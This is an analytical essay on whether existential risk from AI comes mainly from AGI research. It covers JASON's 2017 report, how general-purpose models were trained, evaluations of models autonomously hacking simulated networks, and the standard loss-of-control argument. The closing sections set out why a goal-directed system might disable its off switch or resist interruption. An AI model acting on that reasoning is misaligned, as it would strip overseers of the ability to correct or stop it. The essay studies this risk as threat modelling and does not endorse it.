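# Does Existential Risk from AI Come Mainly from General Intelligence Research?

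## The 2017 claim and the terms it rests on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, played down that risk in a study for the Defense Department, writing that the "existential threats" attributed to AI seem "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. The group traced the fears to "one small area of research within AI", artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims to build machines that can do any task a person can do. The Verge's *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat are 'uninformed'* quoted the passage, and other outlets took it to mean there was no danger, as in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*.

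If the panel was right, a government worried about extinction could watch a few specialist groups and otherwise leave AI alone. That policy could let the danger grow unnoticed in ordinary research if the panel was wrong.

### The panel and its evidence

JASON dates from 1960 and does most of its work in an annual summer study. Its clients have included the Defense and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, an archive of the group's unclassified work. Each summer, 30 to 40 scientists take part in La Jolla, California, and most members are university professors, according to SNAC's archival record *JASON Defense Advisory Group*. JASON picks its own members, which the Federation of American Scientists (2020) regarded as a protection against political appointments. The federation added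 that expertise and independence do not guarantee that the group will be right.

The AI study, number JSR-16-Task-003, is JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, sponsored by the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The panel advised the department to follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, including deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It also recommended a proper engineering discipline for AI, better military data sets and shared computing resources for researchers. The department's AGI portfolio, it said, "should be modest". The remarks about extinction therefore come from a report commissioned to give investment advice, not to forecast catastrophe.

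JASON's members disclosed that they had looked at unclassified basic research and received no briefing on systems that the department was developing. "All briefings to JASON were unclassified, and were largely from the academic community," they wrote, in a passage that Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reprinted. Motherboard's reporter wondered whether the military might have a secret AGI programme, but the academic slant of the briefings probably mattered more. Later in 2017, Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, identified the three largest AGI projects, only one of which was academic, the Human Brain Project in Lausanne. The others were DeepMind, which belonged to Google, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

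### The argument, step by step

The panel's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI research is a small part of AI, whether one counts researchers or money.
2. AGI is not where AI is advancing fastest. The fast progress is in deep learning, and its successes are on specific tasks.
3. The feared outcomes, in which machines escape human control and turn on people, belong to AGI.
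4. Therefore the fears do not describe AI as a field.

Since 2010, multi-layer neural networks had produced a run of successes that few people had foreseen, with the help of large labelled data sets and fast graphics processors. These successes were all narrow. The Verge's reporter wrote that a program that could beat the best human players at Go would still lose to an average player at chess. ITPro quoted the panel as seeing "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

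This was a reasonable description of research in 2017, but it has two gaps as an argument about risk. First, JASON's members explained where the fears came from, which is different from explaining where the danger lies. People may worry about one route to catastrophe because a well-known book describes it, and overlook another that has no such book. Second, the argument depends on an unstated assumption that AGI, if it ever comes, will come from the people who call their work AGI research. Without that assumption, the small size of their field is not reassuring, because general ability might come from the large, fast-moving part of AI instead.

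Some researchers already thought that narrow AI might develop into general AI. In 2016 White House officials asked workshop participants which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. Common answers were that narrow systems would gradually take on broader and less structured tasks until a single system covered a wide range of them, and that AI's separate methods would merge into one. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, reproduces the exchange. The separation that JASON relied on did not last. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that by May 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had AGI as their stated goal.

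JASON's members partly recognized this difficulty. They wrote that the boundary between existing AI and "hoped-for AGI" "keeps being shifted by ...", and they expected this to continue. In computing, people often think a task requires real intelligence until a machine does it, then call it ordinary software. In his submission to the White House, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." This moving boundary weakens the panel's second premise. If every success counts as AI and only unsolved problems count as AGI, then AGI will show little progress in any year, however capable machines become.

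### Two senses of autonomy

The premise that the feared outcomes would come from AGI depends on what JASON meant by autonomy. Its members wrote that the word "conflates two quite different meanings". In the first, a system has "freedom of will or action", as people do, and can set its own goals. In the second, a system responds to what its sensors detect by following rules, possibly very complex ones, without a person directing each step. The panel thought "automatic" was a better word for the second meaning. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the passage at length in its summary of the study.

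JASON classed existing weapons as automatic. Its examples included Northrop Grumman's X-47B, an uncrewed bomber, and the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the South Korean border that can ask a person for a password and shoot if the answer is wrong. JASON said such systems were "not even a small step" towards the autonomy that AGI would have. The panel suspected that the Pentagon's own phrase, "autonomous weapons", was adding to the public's confusion.

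The Verge's reporter argued that the distinction would seem trivial to someone standing in front of a machine gun that cannot understand what they are saying, and that what counts is that responsibility has passed from a human to a machine. This is a fair point about accountability, but it does not rebut JASON's point about extinction. A faulty sentry gun may kill the people in front of it, but it has no plan that extends beyond them and no means of carrying one out.

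The distinction's weakness is that it leaves out systems that receive a goal from people and work out for themselves how to reach it. Such a system has no free will in JASON's sense, and nobody has written down the rules it follows. Much of the concern about control in 2016 was about systems like this. In a submission that MIRI excerpted, Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford asked for research on "interruptibility", meaning how to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist human interference when the interference would reduce its future reward. The designers supply the reward in that example, so the algorithm could resist without inventing a purpose of its own.

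JASON's members had engineering worries that fit this case rather well. They described deep neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate" and said the networks could fail in ways for which people had little intuition and engineers had even less established practice. They doubted whether the usual methods for checking software would work on such networks at all, and they called this a potential roadblock, especially where AI might control lethal force. So the panel saw a problem of reliability and control in the fastest-growing part of mainstream AI, but did not connect it with existential risk.

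### Official and professional opinion in 2016 and 2017

Three months before JASON's report, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which took a similar view. The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a footnote, it acknowledged that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The covering letter described general AI within 20 years as "very unlikely".

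The council's policy advice had a different basis from JASON's. The council described how an AI might design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines were beyond human understanding or control. It did not call this fear uninformed, but held that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term measures were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Those measures were to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on the longer-term ones. This reasoning depends less than JASON's on being right about when AGI will arrive, provided that the near-term measures really are the same.

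Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, published its first panel report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. Peter Stone and 16 co-authors found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The National Science and Technology Council referred readers to the report for a fuller history of the field.

The professional societies took a similar view in their submissions to the White House. Sven Koenig, for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, wrote that superhuman, broadly intelligent machines were decades away "and might never be realized". Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Even without superintelligence,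 Smith worried about control, because AI systems can make decisions faster, and on a much broader scale, than people can monitor. He gave the race for speed in financial trading as an example, called it dangerous, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings.

JASON's appeal to "most computer scientists" was weaker. Many researchers did think superintelligence was remote, but that doesn't mean they thought the risk was negligible. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which AI scientists considered what would follow if machines reached a high, roughly human level of intelligence. On average, they gave a 40% probability to an outcome that was "on balance good" and 8% to "existential catastrophe". An average of 8% hardly suggests that they regarded the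 threat as uninformed. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, had polled researchers himself and concluded that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

People who took the danger seriously often attributed it to AGI, as JASON did. Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, in a 2017 study for the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, wrote that general AI and especially superintelligence "pose a potentially existential threat to humanity". The Washington Times (2017) reported that they called the hypotheses behind this claim speculative but plausible. The *November Newsletter* of Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described AGI as the type of AI that could most readily cause a global catastrophe, since it might outsmart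 humanity and take control of the planet. In 2017, people mostly argued about whether the danger from AGI was real and how soon it might come, and fewer asked whether the danger from AI came mainly from AGI.

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, came closer to asking it. He told Motherboard that he agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He then turned to lethal autonomous weapons, which are not AGI and which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He thought an arms race in these weapons would end with terrorists acquiring them, and he wanted a treaty to prevent it. Tegmark did not describe this as a threat to human survival, but it was a grave, large-scale danger from the kind of AI that JASON had classed as merely automatic.

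### How small was AGI research?

JASON's first premise is the easiest to test, because Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active AGI project. Baum searched journals, conference proceedings, project websites and the press, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, used better search methods and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. They also revised the 2017 figure from 45 to 70. Most of the apparent growth therefore came from better searching, and even the later count is a lower bound.

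By these numbers, AGI was a small specialism with its own society, journal and conference series. Most projects were small or medium-sized, although the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Only nine of the 72 projects in 2020 had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research. The survey found no major strategic military programme, but it relied on open sources and so could not have ruled out a secret one.

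It was also hard to decide which groups belonged on the lists. AlphaGo, the Go program that JASON's members treated as a triumph of narrow AI, came from DeepMind, one of the three largest AGI projects in Baum's survey. Under the panel's distinction, DeepMind's work counts as narrow AI if judged by its product and as AGI research if judged by its ambition. The 2020 list includes Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and Uber AI Labs, which are research arms of large technology companies. A stated aim of AGI is also a poor guide to what a group can build. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they counted these separately.

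### What the terms mean

*Artificial general intelligence* is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. But Fitzgerald and colleagues require only reasoning across a wide range of domains, and they point out that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated. Some companies and executives prefer an economic test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions that require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) recorded that the emphasis in defence circles has since moved to particular abilities, such as automating research or operating alone over long periods.

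JASON used "AGI" to mean both the ability to do any human task and the human-like pursuit of long-term goals. A program can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a program may answer questions on almost any subject and pursue nothing once it has answered. A Go program pursues victory over hundreds of moves but can do nothing else. Anyone who says that a danger "needs AGI" should specify which of the two properties it needs.

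*Narrow AI* is a system for one task or domain, such as predicting protein structures or recognising targets. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

A *general-purpose model* is a single trained model, such as a large language model, that performs many kinds of task, whether or not it counts as AGI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes general-purpose AI as "a much weaker concept" than AGI. It defines the term more broadly than usual, including models that do many different tasks within a single field, such as structural biology, which are more commonly classed as narrow. The JASON panel divided AI into systems for specific tasks and machines with human-like minds. General-purpose models, which became the most widely used AI of the following decade, fit neither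 category.

An *agent* is an AI system, narrow or general, that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. It need not have free will, and its goal can come from any source, so the term covers the case that JASON's two senses of autonomy leave out.

A *global catastrophe* is a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive, whereas an existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers its potential. Surveys set different thresholds for "catastrophe", and their percentages are comparable only if the thresholds match. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, yet the survivors could rebuild. A permanent dictatorship might count as existential with far fewer deaths. Evidence that narrow AI could cause such a pandemic would therefore not, by itself, refute JASON's claim, which is about existential risk.

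### Three questions inside one claim

JASON's phrase "one small area of research" seems to answer three questions at once: who does the dangerous research, whether the danger requires general ability, and whether stopping one line of work would remove it. JASON could be right about one of these and wrong about another.

*Who does the dangerous research?* This is a question about people, institutions and money. Baum's survey supports JASON on the number of declared AGI projects in 2017, but the case of DeepMind shows that counting declared projects does little to identify who does the dangerous research. The answer can also change within a few years while the technical facts about the danger stay the same, so an answer from 2017 is weak evidence of who is doing the work now.

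Whether the danger requires general ability depends on what a machine must be able to do for a given disaster to happen, not on who built it. The question has to be asked separately for each route to disaster. A machine that resists every human attempt to stop it may need skill in many fields at once, while a tool that helps someone design a pathogen may need skill in only one, since a person can supply the rest. General ability might also make a disaster more likely without being necessary for it, a possibility that JASON's either-or wording leaves out.

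A ban on AGI research would rest on a distinction that Manuel Beltran of Boeing drew in one of the 2016 submissions that MIRI collected. Beltran wrote that the benefits of narrow AI were self-evident and that nobody should impede it, while AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Beltran asked for long-term work on the ethics of AGI and did not propose a ban. A ban would remove the danger only if regulators could tell AGI research from other AI research, and only if the permitted research did not produce AGI anyway. It would also be awkward to enforce, because the 72 projects of 2020 were spread over 37 countries and about half of them published their code for anyone to use.

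JASON could therefore be right about one question and wrong about another. If extinction requires general ability but ordinary commercial research produces that ability, a ban on self-described AGI projects would achieve very little, even though the panel was right about the technical requirement. If instead a narrow biological model is enough to help a small group make a pathogen that civilisation could not survive, even a perfectly enforced ban on AGI would not remove that risk.

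## How mainstream AI research came to build general systems

The general-purpose models of 2026 grew out of attempts to translate sentences, finish paragraphs and write computer code. Nearly all the techniques came from deep learning, whose successes JASON's members had considered narrow. But some of the companies that developed those techniques furthest had aimed to build AGI from the start, so the history does not fit neatly into the panel's distinction between narrow AI and AGI research.

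### How the training works

In 2017, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation designed the transformer, a neural network that processes each word of a passage using the words around it. Graphics processors can train it quickly because they work on many words at once. OpenAI took the design and trained it on the simpler task of predicting the next word.

This is *pretraining*. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens, the average loss is

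L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the right token a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and a large part of the public internet can serve as training material.

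In 2018, OpenAI aimed to give a model a general grounding in language, so that it would need only a little further training to do a particular task. Its 2019 model, GPT-2, could do some tasks without any further training. If a person typed "TL;DR" after an article, GPT-2 produced a summary, because a summary usually follows that abbreviation on the internet. The summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article, but nobody had set out to teach GPT-2 to summarise.

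The next gains came from scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The improvement was small but predictable, which gave companies a reason to spend heavily. GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its developers wanted a model that could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They also got a model that could do arithmetic. The full version added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion parameters was right only about half the time. GPT-3 could write simple programs too, although OpenAI had not trained it for that. Researchers could not have predicted from the loss curve when either skill would appear.

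A model that only continues text is awkward to use, because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. *Instruction training* was meant to fix this. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank the model's own. A second network was trained to predict the rankings, and the developers used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Users preferred the result to plain GPT-3, even when the new model had about a hundredth of the parameters. The developers wanted helpful, truthful and inoffensive answers, but the model also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although the extra training included few examples of either.

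Human ratings are slow to collect and raters can be fooled, so developers turned to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public account of this method in January 2025. It rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without showing it how to reason. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model also began to write longer solutions, check its steps and go back to try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of these habits.

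The last step was to connect the model to tools in a loop. A program runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and asks for the next command until the task is finished. Companies built such loops mainly to sell programming assistants. METR measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a person, and estimated in March 2025 that the length the best models could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A loop that can repair a program can also run an experiment, search a company's files or break into a network, since all of these consist of typing commands and reading the output.

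At every step the immediate aim was narrower than the result, though the generality did not surprise everyone. OpenAI bet on scale partly because its founders wanted AGI, and a firm that cared only about translation might have stopped much earlier. AGI research, which JASON called a "small area of research", may therefore be partly responsible for the timing. Once scaling had worked, however, rivals needed only commercial reasons to copy it.

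### The prosaic AI argument

Two months before JASON's report, Paul Christiano, then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, published an argument that conflicted with the panel's division of the field. He thought people might build "prosaic" AGI, which could reproduce human behaviour using known learning methods with more data and computing power, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, partly because such methods had already done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of thought.

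Christiano then predicted that developers would probably train such a system by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that someone can calculate. Profit is easier to calculate than human wishes, so he imagined an automated company that maximised its profit. The company would do good while the law and its shareholders could restrain it, but a far more capable one might manipulate governments as readily as it sold goods. Building the system would not in itself teach anyone how to give it better aims, so he wanted researchers to start on that problem immediately, using existing methods.

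Some researchers at MIRI disagreed about the remedy. They suspected that nobody could make a system of this kind safe, and preferred to work towards AI whose design people understood from first principles. They disagreed less with the premise, and MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that AGI would have much in common with the machine learning of the time.

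The argument has held up well on its main point. Today's general-purpose models came from neural networks, large data sets and trial-and-error learning, all of which were in use in 2016. The transformer was new, but Christiano had listed model architectures among the details he expected to matter little. He was less accurate about which methods would matter first. He expected reinforcement learning to contribute most, but for several years text prediction did, and reinforcement learning became important again only later. He also wrote that if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, which means between 2026 and 2036. Whether current models qualify depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all cognitive tasks", but few people would now say that general ability has to wait for a new theory of intelligence.

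Christiano later worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan's (2021) interview with him. He also co-authored the InstructGPT paper. The technique that made language models into useful assistants thus came partly from people who were trying to make AI safe. This is another reason to doubt that anyone could have separated the dangerous research from the rest in advance.

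### Stated goals, money and staff

By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had AGI as their goal. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would try to build AGI directly, and defined it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. In a 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind treated very capable systems as plausible by 2030. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields.

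Large technology companies have adopted the same language. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team later that year. In China, DeepSeek describes its purpose as AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements also attract investors and recruits, so they are imperfect evidence of what the staff work on, but they do show that AGI is no longer the goal of only a small field.

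Spending on AGI research is harder to measure, because these companies do not report it separately from spending on products, but investment gives a rough idea. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion twice that year. Musk had described its overarching goal as building a good AGI. Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion for 2024. If the index counted all three rounds, the two companies took about 55% of that total and about 17% of the $109.1 billion it recorded for all private AI investment in the United States. Those figures leave out Anthropic and what Google, Meta and Microsoft spent from their own revenues.

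By headcount, the share is far smaller. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. The next month, about 16,000 people registered for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that draws only part of the field. The leading laboratories have since hired thousands more people, but most people who work on AI still work elsewhere, on problems such as medical imaging, logistics and recommendations. JASON's premise that AGI research is small therefore holds for the number of people but not for the money, which pays for the computing power that the largest models depend on.

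### Hacking as a by-product of coding

Offensive hacking is an example of an ability that this kind of training can produce without anyone asking for it, and outsiders can measure it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, and an *exploit* is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, such as taking over the machine. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

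Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on April 7, 2026. The company at first gave access only to selected companies and open source developers so that they could fix their software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributed its skill at hacking to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

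They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, ran Mythos Preview there in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, and gave it about a paragraph of instructions to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities, and ran the program to test them. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a serious bug. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

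Mythos Preview improved abruptly on Anthropic's previous models. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 further cases got as far as controlling the processor's registers. Mozilla had already patched these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the test measured how well the models could exploit bugs, not how well they could find them. In another test, the researchers ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open source software and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step at best, and only once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

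It also found bugs that people had missed for decades. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

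The statement about training comes from the developer, and "not explicitly" leaves room for training in related skills. Anthropic worked hard on programming ability, and finding a security hole is close to debugging. According to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that help a model patch a vulnerability also help it exploit one. Still, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Decoder also reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw such skills increasingly arising from general progress in programming and autonomy.

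AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the institute's own tests of the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-protected one.

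Eight months later AISI had a much harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. The models started on one attacking machine with no domain credentials and were told only to recover a scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password.

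GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its median run took longer than the headline's five hours, at 15.4 hours, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's researchers wrote that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which they had not seen in the institute's earlier tests.

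Zorz lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards off. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had switched off one group of Windows defences for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most real companies depend on cloud services that the simulation lacked. The test does not show where the models' skill came from, because it measures what they can do and not how OpenAI trained them.

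Even so, the result is close to one of OpenAI's own danger thresholds. The company rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal, or if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

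None of this is an existential catastrophe, but it weakens JASON's assumption about who would build dangerous abilities. Anthropic built a model that was strikingly good at hacking while it was improving a product for programmers.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that AI is powerful but denied that its power makes it exceptional. They compared it with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed societies, and objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

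The argument depends on the steps between a capability and its effects. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the tool's adoption by law firms everywhere is diffusion. Each stage can take years, and each gives people a chance to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concluded that governments can worry less about how fast laboratories advance and should focus on deployment. They wrote that this applies even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what such a system can do lie outside it, and better technical design would not remove them.

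They also warned against forecasting social effects from technical ones. Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His 2021 predictions about the technology proved very accurate, but his predictions about society mostly did not. They favoured resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt to harms nobody foresaw.

The most striking results of 2026 came a year after this restatement but do not refute it. The thesis is compatible with powerful AI, and Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to defenders first is the sort of control at deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. That November, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) was still making a related case in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, saying that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". His evidence is about everyday use, where the thesis is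 strongest.

Hacking fits the normal technology view less well. A law firm adopts a tool slowly because it has to satisfy partners, clients and regulators, but a criminal with a capable model does not have to persuade anyone. Defenders are slower, and when Anthropic described the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, over 99% were still unpatched. Slow diffusion delays harm that requires wide adoption, but it can increase harm when one early adopter is enough to cause it and everyone else has to catch up. The normal technology view leaves open how many routes to catastrophe are of the second kind. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and acknowledge that they do not know what comes after it.

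### Doubts about scaling, and about the goal

Other researchers doubted that the method would lead to AGI. In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has long made one of the main arguments for doubt, that text carries too little information about the physical world and that a system which predicts words lacks the model of cause and effect that planning requires.

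Most respondents to the survey may well have been right to doubt scaling if the word means larger networks and more text, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and tools. But if it means the whole programme of neural networks, data and computing power, their doubt looks much less justified now than it did in 2025, because the programme has since passed several milestones that sceptics had thought were far off.

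The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* in September 2026, a week after OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Twenty years earlier, he wrote, even his most sceptical colleagues would have named such a solution, along with AI agents escaping their containment, as the time to panic (Aaronson, 2026). He complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each achievement once it has happened and name another that would change their minds. JASON's members had noticed the same habit in 2017. Aaronson's complaint does not prove that current methods will reach human level at everything, and a mathematical proof cannot answer LeCun's objection about the physical world. But an AI system may be dangerous with only some of the abilities included in the definition of AGI.

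Other critics think AI research should not aim for AGI, whether or not it is feasible. In the same AAAI panel's survey, 77% of respondents prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement because people use it to mean different things. They wanted researchers to set specific goals that others could check, and to involve more people in choosing them.

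This line of criticism continued after the summer's results. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win outright. Sinha (2026) replied in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language distorts people's understanding of computer systems and derails policy, and that fear of rogue artificial minds and utopian hype rely on the same broken metaphors. The point about language is fair, and a government that treated "superintelligence" as a finish line might well race towards it recklessly. The criticism applies less to measurements like AISI's, which record whether a model got into a network, whatever anyone calls it. Dropping the goal of superintelligence also would not remove the abilities already present in products that companies sell for other reasons.

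## Loss of control: which steps need general intelligence

JASON's members tied the fear of extinction to machines that escape human control and turn on people. Researchers now usually call this *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. It seems the most likely of all the routes to catastrophe to need general intelligence, because a machine would have to be good at many things to keep running while the whole world tried to switch it off. If a narrow system could cause loss of control, the panel's technical claim would be in serious doubt.

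### The standard argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the core idea at the first academic conference on AGI. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm, because it will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers take care to prevent this. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Put together, their argument has four steps:

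1. A capable system pursues some goal, which need not be one that people would approve of.
2. For most goals, it is useful to stay switched on and to have more resources.
3. The system plans better than the people who try to stop it.
4. People cannot recover control afterwards.

A system does not need broad abilities to have a goal, as any chess program shows. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If so, greater ability does not guarantee better goals, and an extremely capable system might have no final goal except making paperclips.

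Bostrom's term for the usefulness of survival and resources is *instrumental convergence*, and a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a robot has the job of fetching coffee and succeeds with probability p if nobody interferes. There is a chance s that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability (1 − s)p. If it disables the switch, it succeeds with probability p − c, where c is what it loses by spending time on the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan whenever

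sp > c

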